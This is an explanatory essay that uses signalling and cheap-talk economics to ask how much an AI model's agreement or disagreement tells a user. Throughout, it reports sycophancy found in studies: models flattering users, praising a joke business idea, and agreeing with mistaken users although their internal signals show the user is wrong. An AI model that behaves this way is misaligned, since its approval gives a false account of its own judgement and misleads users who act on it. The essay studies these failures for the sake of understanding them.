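# When an AI Assistant's Disagreement Is Evidence: Cheap Talk, Costly Signals and Sycophancy

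## What a user can learn from an assistant's disagreement

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that developers train to answer questions, comment on people's work and give advice. They tend to agree with their users, so a user may wonder how informative that agreement is, and whether disagreement is more informative. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, in which an informed party advises an uninformed one and may have reasons to slant the advice. Most of this work was not about language models, so applying its results to an assistant is usually an inference, though some recent papers do so explicitly.

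Suppose a user drafts a plan to deliver cooked lunches to small offices. She pastes it into an assistant and says she likes it. The assistant replies that the plan is seriously flawed because every delivery loses money at the price she has set.

How far this should lower her opinion of the plan depends on what the assistant would have written if the plan had been sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the general principle: an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if and only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, turns the principle into arithmetic:

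odds of a flaw after the reply = odds of a flaw before the reply × P(reply | flaw) ÷ P(reply | no flaw)

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the assistant reports a serious flaw in plans that have one, divided by the rate at which it reports one in plans that don't. Suppose a user thinks her plan has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the assistant reports a serious flaw in 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. If it reports a flaw in her plan, the likelihood ratio of 6 raises the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. If it approves the plan, the ratio is 40% over 90%, and her estimate falls to 10%. But if the assistant reports a serious flaw in 60% of plans whether or not they have one, the ratio is 1, and she should stay at 20% however stern the reply sounds.

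Doctors read diagnostic tests the same way, dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate. People with different starting opinions can then still agree on how strong the evidence is. If the user's business partner had put the chance of a flaw at only 2%, the same reply would raise his estimate to about 11%. He would be interpreting the assistant's disagreement correctly and would still think the plan was probably fine.

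In practice, nobody tells the user the 60% and the 10%. Much of the debate about assistants' disagreement is about what those two numbers are and whether a user could ever find out.

### The lunch plan as a signalling problem

*Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. The *sender* (here the assistant) knows something about the state of the world and sends a message. The *receiver* (the user) reads it, updates her beliefs and acts. The sender's signalling policy gives the probability of each message in each state, so the 60% and the 10% describe one policy. In the paper's model, the sender observes the state exactly and the receiver knows the policy, but neither assumption fits the lunch plan very well.

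The assistant has a *private signal*, which is what its own knowledge indicates about the plan before the user's enthusiasm influences the reply. That signal can be wrong, since a model may misjudge what couriers charge. A reply can therefore mislead because the signal is wrong or because the reply departs from a correct signal. To separate the two, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, analysed only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The equivalent for the lunch plan would be to submit it with no hint of who wrote it or what the writer thinks of it.

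*Cheap talk* is a message that takes no effort or money to send, binds no one and cannot be verified. An assistant can produce "this plan has a serious flaw" as easily as "this plan is excellent", and if it gives no checkable reason, both are cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm that has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally is happiest in the job that suits her, she can say how able she is and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, the firm learns nothing from her word. By analogy, an assistant would resemble Sally in the first case if its rewards depended on the user making a sound decision, and in the second if they depended only on pleasing the user.

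The second Sally might turn to a *costly signal*, a message or act that is credible because it is easier or more rewarding for a sender whose claim is true. Economists associate the idea with Michael Spence, who studied education as a signal to employers. For example, a human consultant who says the lunch plan loses money could offer to refund her fee if an accountant finds that the deliveries make money. The offer costs her little if she has found a real loss and a lot if she is bluffing. This difference makes the offer evidence, since an expense that was the same for honest and bluffing consultants would not help anyone tell them apart.

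A user can check *verifiable evidence* herself, so she doesn't have to judge whether the sender is credible. For example, the assistant might say that food, packaging and courier cost $11 a lunch, while the price is $9.50. She can get quotes to check those costs. Real replies often combine a calculation she can verify with a judgement she can't, such as that offices would refuse to pay $12.

A sender has *commitment* when it is bound in advance to a rule linking what it knows to what it says. Babichenko and colleagues treat the absence of commitment as the defining feature of cheap talk. If a developer could bind an assistant, before any plan arrived, to flag every plan whose costs exceed its price, the assistant would have commitment.

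### Babbling and pooling

An assistant is *babbling* if its verdict on the lunch plan is unrelated to the plan's quality. It still praises some plans and criticises others, but each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1. Farrell and Rabin explain why every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, a stable situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. A sender whose messages are ignored may as well send noise, and a receiver is right to ignore noise. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd when the two sides share a language and the speaker has no motive to mislead. People start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

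*Pooling* is a different failure, in which the sender gives the same message whatever its private signal, as an assistant would if it approved every plan. Battigalli (2025) states in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium* that the expected message leaves the receiver's belief unchanged, and that Bayes' rule does not determine her belief after any other message. Approval therefore leaves the user at 20%. If the assistant disagrees anyway, applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero, because she thought disagreement was impossible whether or not the plan was flawed. The flaw may be so glaring that it overcame the assistant's habit of approval, but the developer may also have changed the model, or the assistant may have confused her file with another.

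Game theorists deal with this by adding assumptions. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, signalling games often have many equilibria because these beliefs can be chosen freely, so theorists need "refinements", which further restrict what a receiver may conclude from an unexpected message. Babichenko and colleagues describe one convention in which the receiver treats an unexpected message like one of the expected ones. Approval is the only expected message here, so under this convention the user would stay at 20%. The common intuition that a yes-man's rare "no" must mean something therefore needs an assumption that the pooling model does not include.

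Real assistants disagree often enough for the likelihood ratio to exist. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on a benchmark that measures agreement with users' stated opinions. The model agreed 71.7% of the time with no special instructions and 89.5% of the time when told to put agreement ahead of accuracy. These percentages rule out pooling in the literal sense, where the assistant always agrees. They are not likelihood ratios, because the benchmark does not separate users who are right from users who are wrong.

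### Preference training and the meanings of sycophancy

Developers shape an assistant's replies partly through *preference training*, which is training a model on people's judgements of which answer is better, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement step. The company has the model respond to a prompt, rates the responses, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings can combine several measures, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training therefore rewards truth only to the extent that the ratings do, and users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

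OpenAI published that account after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, days after release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* includes a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT called a joke business idea, selling "shit on a stick", genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. This is a single anecdote, but an assistant that praises that plan would probably also praise the lunch plan with or without the flaw, so its praise would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

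This is *sycophancy* in the sense that matters for evidence: agreement that follows the user's apparent view instead of the facts. Researchers use the word more widely. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or implicit. Applied to the lunch plan, their scheme looks like this:

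| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The assistant states that the price covers the costs | The assistant helps with the marketing section and lets the price stand |
| Person | The assistant calls the user a gifted entrepreneur | The assistant leaves out criticism that might hurt her feelings |

Of the 70 papers, 44 covered models explicitly agreeing with errors on verifiable matters, while only 11 covered models continuing without correcting a false premise.

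Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct answer after the user pushes back scored highest, at 2.13, and unwarranted praise scored 1.74. Omitting feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored only 0.39, not far from neutral. Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, any two of them were likely to draw its boundary in different places: the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, on a scale where 1 would be perfect agreement. (They were more united on the cause. Some 88.7% blamed mainly preference training, though that is a survey of opinion and no substitute for an experiment.)

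The loose use of "sycophancy" affects how models are ranked. The SycEval benchmark, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic.

The user with the lunch plan has two behaviours to worry about, agreement with a false claim and withheld criticism. The experts barely counted withheld criticism as sycophancy, but both behaviours make a reply without objections more likely when the plan is flawed, so both make approval weaker evidence that the plan is sound. Praise for her talents is separate, since an assistant can call the idea bold and still tell her that the deliveries lose money. Vennemeyer and colleagues accordingly define sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as distinct behaviours.

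The *sycophancy rate*, λ, is the share of replies in which the assistant agrees regardless of its private signal, and the *contrarian rate*, κ, is the share in which it disagrees regardless of that signal.

### Four views of the same reply

There are four broad views of what the user should make of the assistant's objection.

- The assistant's words are cheap talk, and inform her only as far as the interests behind them match her own.
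- The objection is credible because it is unwelcome: training pushes the assistant towards approval, so a disagreement that appears in spite of the push probably has something behind it.
- Disagreement can be an empty habit, a show of independence that greets sound plans as readily as flawed ones.
- A trained model should not be modelled as a player with aims, and the way to learn what its disagreement means is to measure how often it objects to flawed plans and to sound ones.

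These views differ first on whether the assistant has a stake in its reply. Cheap talk and costly signals are theories about senders who gain or lose by what the receiver does. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of theory to language models. They gave eight models a payoff that conflicted with the receiver's and found that the models revealed considerably more than the theory's most informative equilibrium predicts. But a payoff written into a prompt may not be a stake in the sense the theory requires. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs and assume no intent behind it.

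Whether an assistant's disagreement tracks the truth is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models, or between business plans and medical questions. Even when it does track the truth, users may not recognize this and may disregard it. Naveed and Fain found some reason for concern about this. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong or alternative answer, a model instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the model without instructions. People who used the two versions for policy discussions and help with emails rated the more accurate one less trustworthy.

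## The view that an assistant's words are cheap talk

On this view, a user who reads that her lunch plan is seriously flawed should consider what the assistant stands to gain if she believes it. She learns nothing from the reply's bluntness, since the assistant can write harsh words as easily as kind ones. Hasani Balyani and colleagues choose the cheap-talk model for AI advisers because an adviser that writes after seeing the relevant facts cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify.

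Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser with slanted interests can still tell the listener something true, and that the message gets vaguer as their interests diverge. (Their proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired. The theorem itself was correct.)

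### How much a slanted assistant can say

Suppose the plan's quality, ω, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (hopeless) and 1 (excellent). The assistant knows ω and sends a message, and the user then settles on a rating, a. She wants the rating to be accurate. The assistant wants it to be too high by an amount b:

user's loss = (a − ω)²

assistant's loss = (a − ω − b)²

If b is 0.12, the assistant would like a plan worth 0.40 to get a rating of 0.52.

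Exact reports cannot stay credible under this conflict. If the user took numbers at face value, the assistant would report 0.52 for the plan worth 0.40. If she learned to subtract 0.12, it would do better to report 0.64, and so on. Vague reports can stay credible, because an assistant that can say only "weak" or "good" must exaggerate by a lot or not at all.

So let the messages divide the scale into intervals, with each message reporting only which interval the plan is in. The user's best rating is then the midpoint of that interval. Take three neighbouring boundaries, x < y < z. An assistant whose plan lies exactly at y must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above, since otherwise assistants with plans just to one side of y would switch messages. Its ideal rating is y + b, so y + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

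y + b = ½ × [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, the lengths add up to 1 when

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Because ℓ must be positive, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest such N is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

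With b = 0.12, two intervals fit (2bN(N − 1) is 0.48) but three do not (it is 1.44). The boundary between the two is at (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the user reads the lower message as 0.13 and the upper one as 0.63. If a plan is worth exactly 0.26, the assistant would like a rating of 0.38. That is 0.25 away from both readings, so the assistant is indifferent between the two messages, as the derivation requires.

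The user rates a plan 0.13 after the unflattering message and 0.63 after the flattering one. If a plan is worth 0.20, the assistant's ideal rating is 0.32. That is closer to 0.13, so it sends the unflattering message even though the user will then underrate the plan. If the plan is worth 0.30, the ideal rating is 0.42. That is closer to 0.63, so the assistant sends the flattering message, and the user rates the plan at more than twice its worth.

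Two intervals are possible only when b is below 0.25. As b rises towards 0.25, the lower interval shrinks to nothing, and from 0.25 upwards only one interval is left. This case is called babbling, and in it the user rates every plan 0.5 whatever she reads. The last column below gives the reduction in her expected squared error compared with having no advice.

| Slant b | Most messages possible | Interval lengths, worst plans first | Reduction in the user's error |
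|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.33, 0.65 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10, 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Criticism is more specific than praise in every row with more than one message. At b = 0.12, the critical message lowers the user's rating from 0.5 to 0.13, while the approving one raises it only to 0.63. So the cheap-talk view already implies that disagreement from a slanted assistant should change the user's rating more than agreement does, even if disagreement isn't a costly signal. The choice of words doesn't matter either, as long as the user knows how the assistant uses them. If the assistant calls the worst quarter of plans "promising" and the rest "brilliant", the user should read "promising" as 0.13.

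Babbling remains an equilibrium at every value of b, since a single interval always fits. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns anything, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. But nothing in the model makes them play it. The standard refinements cannot choose among cheap-talk equilibria, as Zeng (2025) notes in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*. Zeng proposes a new criterion that sometimes can, based on which equilibrium the sender prefers.

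The threshold of 0.25 also applies only to this simple example. Babichenko and colleagues proved that in general, with many possible states and actions, deciding whether any equilibrium is better for the receiver than babbling is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. A real user is even worse off, because she doesn't know b.

### An assistant that wants only approval

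The slanted assistant above still cares about the truth. It wants a bad plan to be overrated by 0.12, but not by 0.6. Suppose instead that the assistant wants every plan rated as highly as possible, whatever the plan is worth.

The two-message arrangement then breaks down. An assistant that sees a plan worth 0.05 can choose between ratings of 0.13 and 0.63, and it chooses 0.63. Every other assistant does the same, so the approving message now covers all plans, and the user should read it as 0.5. Lipnowski and Ravid state the general rule in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020): when the sender's preferences don't depend on the truth, every message it uses in equilibrium must leave it equally well off. Otherwise, the sender would always use the message that left it better off.

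They illustrate this with a think tank advising a lawmaker. If the lawmaker can only accept or reject a single reform, and the think tank simply wants it passed, the advice can't make either of them better off. The lunch plan looks much like this case if the user is only deciding whether to launch and the assistant only wants her to be pleased with her idea.

Adding a second reform changes the result. Suppose exactly one of two reforms is good, each is equally likely to be the good one, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank gets 2 if he passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1, and 0 if he passes neither. It recommends reform 2 whenever reform 2 is good and a third of the time when reform 1 is good. Otherwise it recommends reform 1. When it recommends reform 2, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure that reform 2 is good. He is indifferent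 between passing it and passing neither, and passes it half the time, so the think tank gets 1 on average. When it recommends reform 1, he is certain that reform 1 is good and passes it, so the think tank again gets 1. It therefore gains nothing by switching its recommendation.

The think tank has gained credibility by making its favourite recommendation less reliable, and the lawmaker can fully trust the recommendation that goes against the think tank's leanings. The think tank would still prefer to be able to commit in advance, which would raise its average payoff in this example from 1 to 5/3.

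Lipnowski and Ravid analyze two other exceptions. A salesperson who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which product the buyer chooses can credibly tell the buyer which one is best. A broker who earns a fee on every trade, whether the investor buys or sells, can credibly tell the investor whether his holdings should be above or below some cutoff.

Neither example is about AI, but both apply fairly directly to assistants. An assistant whose goal is to please the user, no matter what she is pleased with, has no reason to mislead her about which of her three menus is best. Its claim that the best menu is good enough to launch is much weaker evidence. A user who suspects flattery would therefore learn more by asking it to rank several plans than by asking whether one plan is good.

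These exceptions require the sender to find the messages exactly equally attractive, which may be unrealistic for real advisers. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, added small random variations to the sender's preferences that only the sender knows. Persuasion then becomes impossible in almost all cases where the two sides' preferences are statistically independent. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, instead let the sender care slightly about the truth in games with two possible states. Some equilibria disappear, but at least one that gives the sender's best payoff always remains. Whether the think-tank equilibrium is robust may therefore depend on what the simple model leaves out, and nobody knows which of these changes is more realistic for an assistant.

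### The worker who reports what the boss thinks

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows what pleases the user but has no particular interest in her opinion. In practice, she often states her opinion before the assistant answers. Prendergast studied the closest workplace equivalent in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), where firms judge workers subjectively and workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisors' views.

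*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises the model. A boss wants to estimate a number. She has a rough estimate of her own and employs a worker who can get a better one by working harder. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so she can reward careful work only by paying him according to how close his report is to her own estimate.

Suppose the worker is estimating how many lunches local offices would buy each week. He surveys them and arrives at 200. If he knows nothing about the boss's opinion, his best guess at her estimate is also 200, since hers is a noisy estimate of the same number. He therefore reports honestly and has a reason to survey carefully.

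Now he hears a rumour that she expects 300. If his survey and the rumour are equally good guides to what she thinks, he should report 250, even though the survey may be a much better guide to how many lunches the offices would buy. If she tells him that she expects 300, he should report 300, and the survey has no effect on his report.

Prendergast argues that the conformity comes from the firm's need to make people work. Pay that rewards effort also rewards guessing the boss's opinion, so a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disagree that firms must choose between effort and honesty. They design "integrity contracts" under which the worker provides both. If they are right, yes-men result from badly designed rewards, and subjective judgement alone doesn't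 make them inevitable.

A model in preference training is in a similar position to the worker. A rater who compares two comments on a business plan usually doesn't know how the business turned out, so she has to judge them against her own impression. Some evidence suggests that this rewards conformity. *PARROT* (2025), a paper that introduces a sycophancy benchmark, reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 pairwise comparisons of answers and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%. That incentive is real but modest, and much weaker than a pay scheme based entirely on agreement with the boss.

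The comparison is imperfect in other ways. The worker expects to be paid for the report he is writing, while a deployed model normally receives no reward for its current reply, and training has already shaped its habits. The rater and the user are often different people, so the model learns a general tendency to side with whoever is asking. Developers can also include correctness in the ratings, as OpenAI does, much as a firm might sometimes find out how many lunches it sold.

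Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses don't behave as the model predicts. In the model, the boss should hide her estimate until the last moment, because revealing it removes the worker's reason to investigate. But real bosses surrounded by yes-men tend to announce their opinions. The post suggests that they may do this to display dominance, or because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The user who pastes in her lunch plan and says she likes it is behaving like these bosses.

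An assistant's high accuracy doesn't prove that its agreement is informative. If a user is right about 80% of her plans, an assistant that always repeats her opinion will also be right 80% of the time, but she learns nothing from it because she already knew her own opinion.

### Whether sycophancy is babbling

The idea that a sycophantic assistant is playing a babbling equilibrium is an inference from the economics. The literature on language models comes close to this claim without quite stating it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat AI advisers as cheap-talk senders, but the models they tested were far from babbling. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) formally describes sycophancy as a mixture of motives and makes no claim about equilibrium.

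An assistant that always agrees is technically pooling, not babbling, but the outcome is the same if the user responds rationally. Lipnowski and Ravid define an outcome by the receiver's final beliefs and the sender's payoff, and under both pooling and babbling the receiver keeps the belief she started with.

For either label to fit, the assistant must have information that its reply leaves out. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, provides fairly direct evidence of this. The study covered twelve models from five developers, all open-weight, which means anyone can inspect their internal workings. Pandey ranked the models' attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text, by how differently they behaved when the model read true and false statements. Pandey then ranked them by how differently they behaved when a user stated a correct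 or an incorrect opinion about a trivia question. Much the same heads came top of both rankings, with a median overlap of 67%.

Pandey then switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Its rate of agreeing with mistaken users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So those heads seem to carry a signal that the user is wrong, which the model needs to disagree with the user but not to judge facts. When the model gives in, the signal is still present, but something later in the network overrides it. The signal is also present in models that give in less often. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave in 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for its predecessor, but the overlap between the two sets of heads was only slightly smaller.

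This evidence has important gaps, because Pandey tested single replies rather than long conversations and could not test the leading closed models. The findings on false statements also may not extend to opinions. When models agreed with a user about a contested question, they used many of the same heads, but the signal in those heads was unrelated to the one for false statements. In the lunch plan, a model might well register that $9.50 does not cover costs of $11 and still approve the price. It is much less clear that the model privately holds a view about whether offices would enjoy the food.

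Behavioural tests also find that models sometimes withhold correct answers when users disagree, at rates that vary considerably between models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly, and still answers correctly when the options swap places. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer in response to at least one wrong user opinion on 32.8% of these questions. It kept the right answer on the rest, whereas a babbling assistant's answers would be unrelated to the information it had. Pushback without reasons changed 38.6% of Llama's answers but only 10.7% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's.

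The babbling reading also requires the assistant to have a stake in approval. Training supplies something like one, as the 6% estimate suggests, but it is harder to say whether the finished model has one. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* fits models' replies to a theory of human politeness, in which a speaker weighs being informative against being kind and against appearing to be both. The paper predicted that sycophancy would show up as a high weight on appearances and a low weight on being informative. Models fitted this pattern when a prompt told them to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback. Models can therefore behave as if they had a stake in approval, but because they were following an instruction, the result is weak evidence about their ordinary motives.

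The last requirement is that the user rationally ignore the assistant's approval, and the reading probably fails here. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that sycophancy is dangerous because biased replies reinforce what people already believe. That danger would not arise in a babbling equilibrium, because the user would know that the praise was empty and her confidence in the lunch plan would not change. If the praise makes her more confident, she is not giving the best response to an uninformative message, so the situation is not an equilibrium. An assistant that always agrees would then be worse for her than babbling, because she would be acting on its approval.

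## The view that disagreement is credible because it is unwelcome

An assistant might approve of the lunch plan because the plan is sound or because the assistant tends to flatter the user, but flattery can't explain an objection. On this view, the user should take the objection at least as seriously as she would one from an honest adviser.

### Why a biased adviser can be useful

Political scientists made this argument long before language models existed. In 1985 Randall Calvert modelled a decision-maker who receives imperfect advice, and showed that under reasonable conditions she should prefer sources that share her leanings, even if biased advice is no easier to get and has no value in itself. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the model to foreign policy. Myers argues that a biased adviser can warn a leader that a proposal would do harm by making an unexpected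 recommendation, and that a neutral adviser cannot give the same warning.

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) shows why with a simple model of a policy maker and a public project, which also applies to the lunch plan. Suppose the business will make anything from a $10,000 loss to a $10,000 profit in its first year, with every amount equally likely. The user would enjoy running it enough to accept a loss of up to $6,000. She can consult an accountant, who cares only about the money, or a friend who, like her, would accept a loss of up to $6,000. Both know what the business will make but will say only "yes" or "no".

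The accountant says no whenever the business would lose money. The average loss in those cases is $5,000, which the user would accept, so she launches even when he says no. The friend says no only if the loss would exceed $6,000. The average loss in those cases is $8,000, so she drops the plan. The friend's "yes" is weaker than the accountant's because it implies an average profit of $2,000 rather than $5,000.

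In general, if results range from −t to t and the adviser tolerates a loss of up to a, the average result is −(t + a)/2 after a "no" and (t − a)/2 after a "yes". Both fall as the adviser becomes more enthusiastic. But more enthusiasm isn't always better for the user. A friend who tolerates a $9,000 loss says no only 5% of the time and approves plans that would lose $7,000 or $8,000, which she would want to avoid. Letterie and Swank find that the best adviser is exactly as biased as the person taking the advice.

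Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, agrees that someone with a strong opinion gets little from an adviser who is quick to recommend the alternative, but worries more about the consequences of choosing like-minded advisers. People who do so mostly hear that they were right, and their opinions can diverge from other people's. A user who chose a flattering assistant for its rare objections would have the same problem.

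Voters seem to discount advice in roughly this way. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of a Democrat influenced voters less than one from a neutral or right-leaning newspaper, and that a right-leaning newspaper's endorsement of a Republican was likewise less influential.

The friend's "no" is strong evidence because he objects only to the worst plans. A flattering assistant may instead approve some share of plans more or less at random, including terrible ones.

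### A model in which flattery is random

Suppose the assistant's private signal about whether the user is right is correct with probability q. At rate λ, the assistant agrees whatever the signal. Otherwise it reports the signal honestly. It therefore disagrees only when it is not flattering her and its signal is against her:

P(disagreement | user wrong) = (1 − λ)q

P(disagreement | user right) = (1 − λ)(1 − q)

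In the likelihood ratio of disagreement, the factor (1 − λ) cancels, which leaves

q/(1 − q)

So the strength of an objection does not depend on how sycophantic the assistant is. Agreement has no such protection, because flattery adds λ to its probability in both cases:

likelihood ratio of agreement = [λ + (1 − λ)q] ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − q)]

As λ approaches 1, this ratio falls towards 1. The table gives results for a signal that is right 90% of the time and a user who starts out 50% sure. The last column is the average information in a reply, in bits. A reply that always settled the question would provide 1 bit.

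| Sycophancy rate λ | Ratio of disagreement | Ratio of agreement | Share of replies that disagree | Bits per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 2.5 | 35% | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 1.5 | 20% | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.1 | 5% | 0.03 |

At λ = 0.6, an objection is as strong a piece of evidence as one from an honest assistant, but the average reply carries only a quarter as much information. This is because the assistant objects less often, in only 20% of replies, and its approval in the other 80% is weak evidence.

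Take a user who is 90% sure that her price covers her costs. Her odds of being wrong are 1 to 9. If the assistant disagrees, the ratio of 9 makes the odds even, and her confidence falls to 50%. If it agrees, her confidence rises only to 93%. She would get an objection about 7% of the time, and half of those objections would be mistaken, even though the assistant's signal is right 90% of the time. This is because she is rarely wrong in the first place. (She also has to notice the objection. Readers often miss an indirect one, as *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found.)

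In the random model, a flattering assistant's "no" is exactly as bad news as a neutral adviser's, because random flattery suppresses serious and trivial objections alike. Letterie and Swank make the stronger claim that an enthusiastic adviser's "no" is worse news than a neutral adviser's. The popular idea that a yes-man's "no" deserves extra weight therefore depends on there being a threshold of seriousness above which the adviser objects. Even the random model's weaker claim fails if the assistant sometimes disagrees regardless of its signal.

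### When flattery depends on the question or the user

The cancellation also requires flattery to be unrelated to the truth. If the assistant suppresses objections at different rates depending on whether the user is wrong or right, then

ratio of disagreement = q/(1 − q) × (1 − λ when she is wrong)/(1 − λ when she is right)

When she is right, any objection the assistant suppresses is a mistaken one. If it suppresses 60% of its correct objections and 80% of its mistaken ones, the ratio doubles from 9 to 18. If those percentages are reversed, the ratio halves from 9 to 4.5.

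The experimental evidence mostly supports the higher figure. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then challenged each model with a different answer from another model. When the tested model was wrong, the challenging answer was correct. In every scenario, models accepted the challenge less often when their own first answer was right. Better arguments for the correct answer could explain some of this, but in some scenarios the challenge gave an answer without any reasoning.

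In an experiment on somewhat older models, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, included a user's wrong suggestion in the question itself. In 23 of 24 comparisons across six models, the model adopted the suggestion more often if it had answered incorrectly without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, adopted the suggestion 45% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 17% of the time when it had been right. Feng and colleagues suggest that models are easier to sway when they are less confident. Because the suggestions were always wrong, they could not test what happens when a model is wrong and the user is right.

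An extreme case is an assistant that disagrees only on easy questions. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and the assistant's signal is right 99% of the time on easy ones and 81% on hard ones, so the average is still 90%. If the assistant is honest about easy questions and always agrees on hard ones, its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 99, while its agreement on a hard question has a ratio of 1.

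This helps the user less than it seems to, because easy questions are usually easy for her too. If she is right about them 99% of the time, an objection with a ratio of 99 again leaves her at 50%. The assistant also never helps with difficult questions. It would tell her that $9.50 doesn't cover costs of $11, but its silence about whether offices would pay $12 wouldn't be evidence either way.

An assistant might instead be honest with hesitant users and always agree with confident ones. For a hesitant user, an objection is still nine times as likely when she is wrong as when she is right. If she is 60% sure that she is right, it lowers her confidence to 14%. A user who is 90% sure never gets an objection, so the assistant doesn't help the most confident users find their mistakes.

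This pattern can also mislead anyone who measures disagreement across all users. Suppose half the users are hesitant and right 60% of the time, and the other half are confident and right 90% of the time. The assistant objects to 72% of wrong claims and 4% of right ones, a ratio of 18. That is twice the ratio among hesitant users alone, because hesitant users are wrong more often. A hesitant user who already knows she is hesitant should use 9, since using 18 would count her own doubts twice.

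The closest experimental evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who sometimes attributed the wrong suggestion to a Stanford professor instead of the user. This usually made models more likely to adopt it. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen-2.5-7B abandoned a correct answer 38% of the time when the suggestion came from the user and 84% of the time when it came from the professor. For OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasoned step by step, the rates were 1.3% and 11.6%. If claims about the user's own expertise have a similar effect, someone who mentions her ten years in catering should expect fewer objections and be less reassured when there are none.

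### What persistence adds

Suppose the user replies to the objection with "Are you sure?" and the assistant holds its position. How much this should move her depends on how often the assistant would have backed down if it had been wrong. Let a be the share of its first answers that are right, k the rate at which it abandons right answers under challenge, and c the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. Then

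P(right | held firm) = a(1 − k) ÷ [a(1 − k) + (1 − a)(1 − c)]

Holding firm multiplies the odds that the assistant is right by (1 − k)/(1 − c). This raises the odds only if the assistant is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. If it never changes its mind, k and c are both zero and its persistence is no evidence that it is right. On questions with more than two possible answers, the formula gives a minimum, because the assistant may also replace one wrong answer with another.

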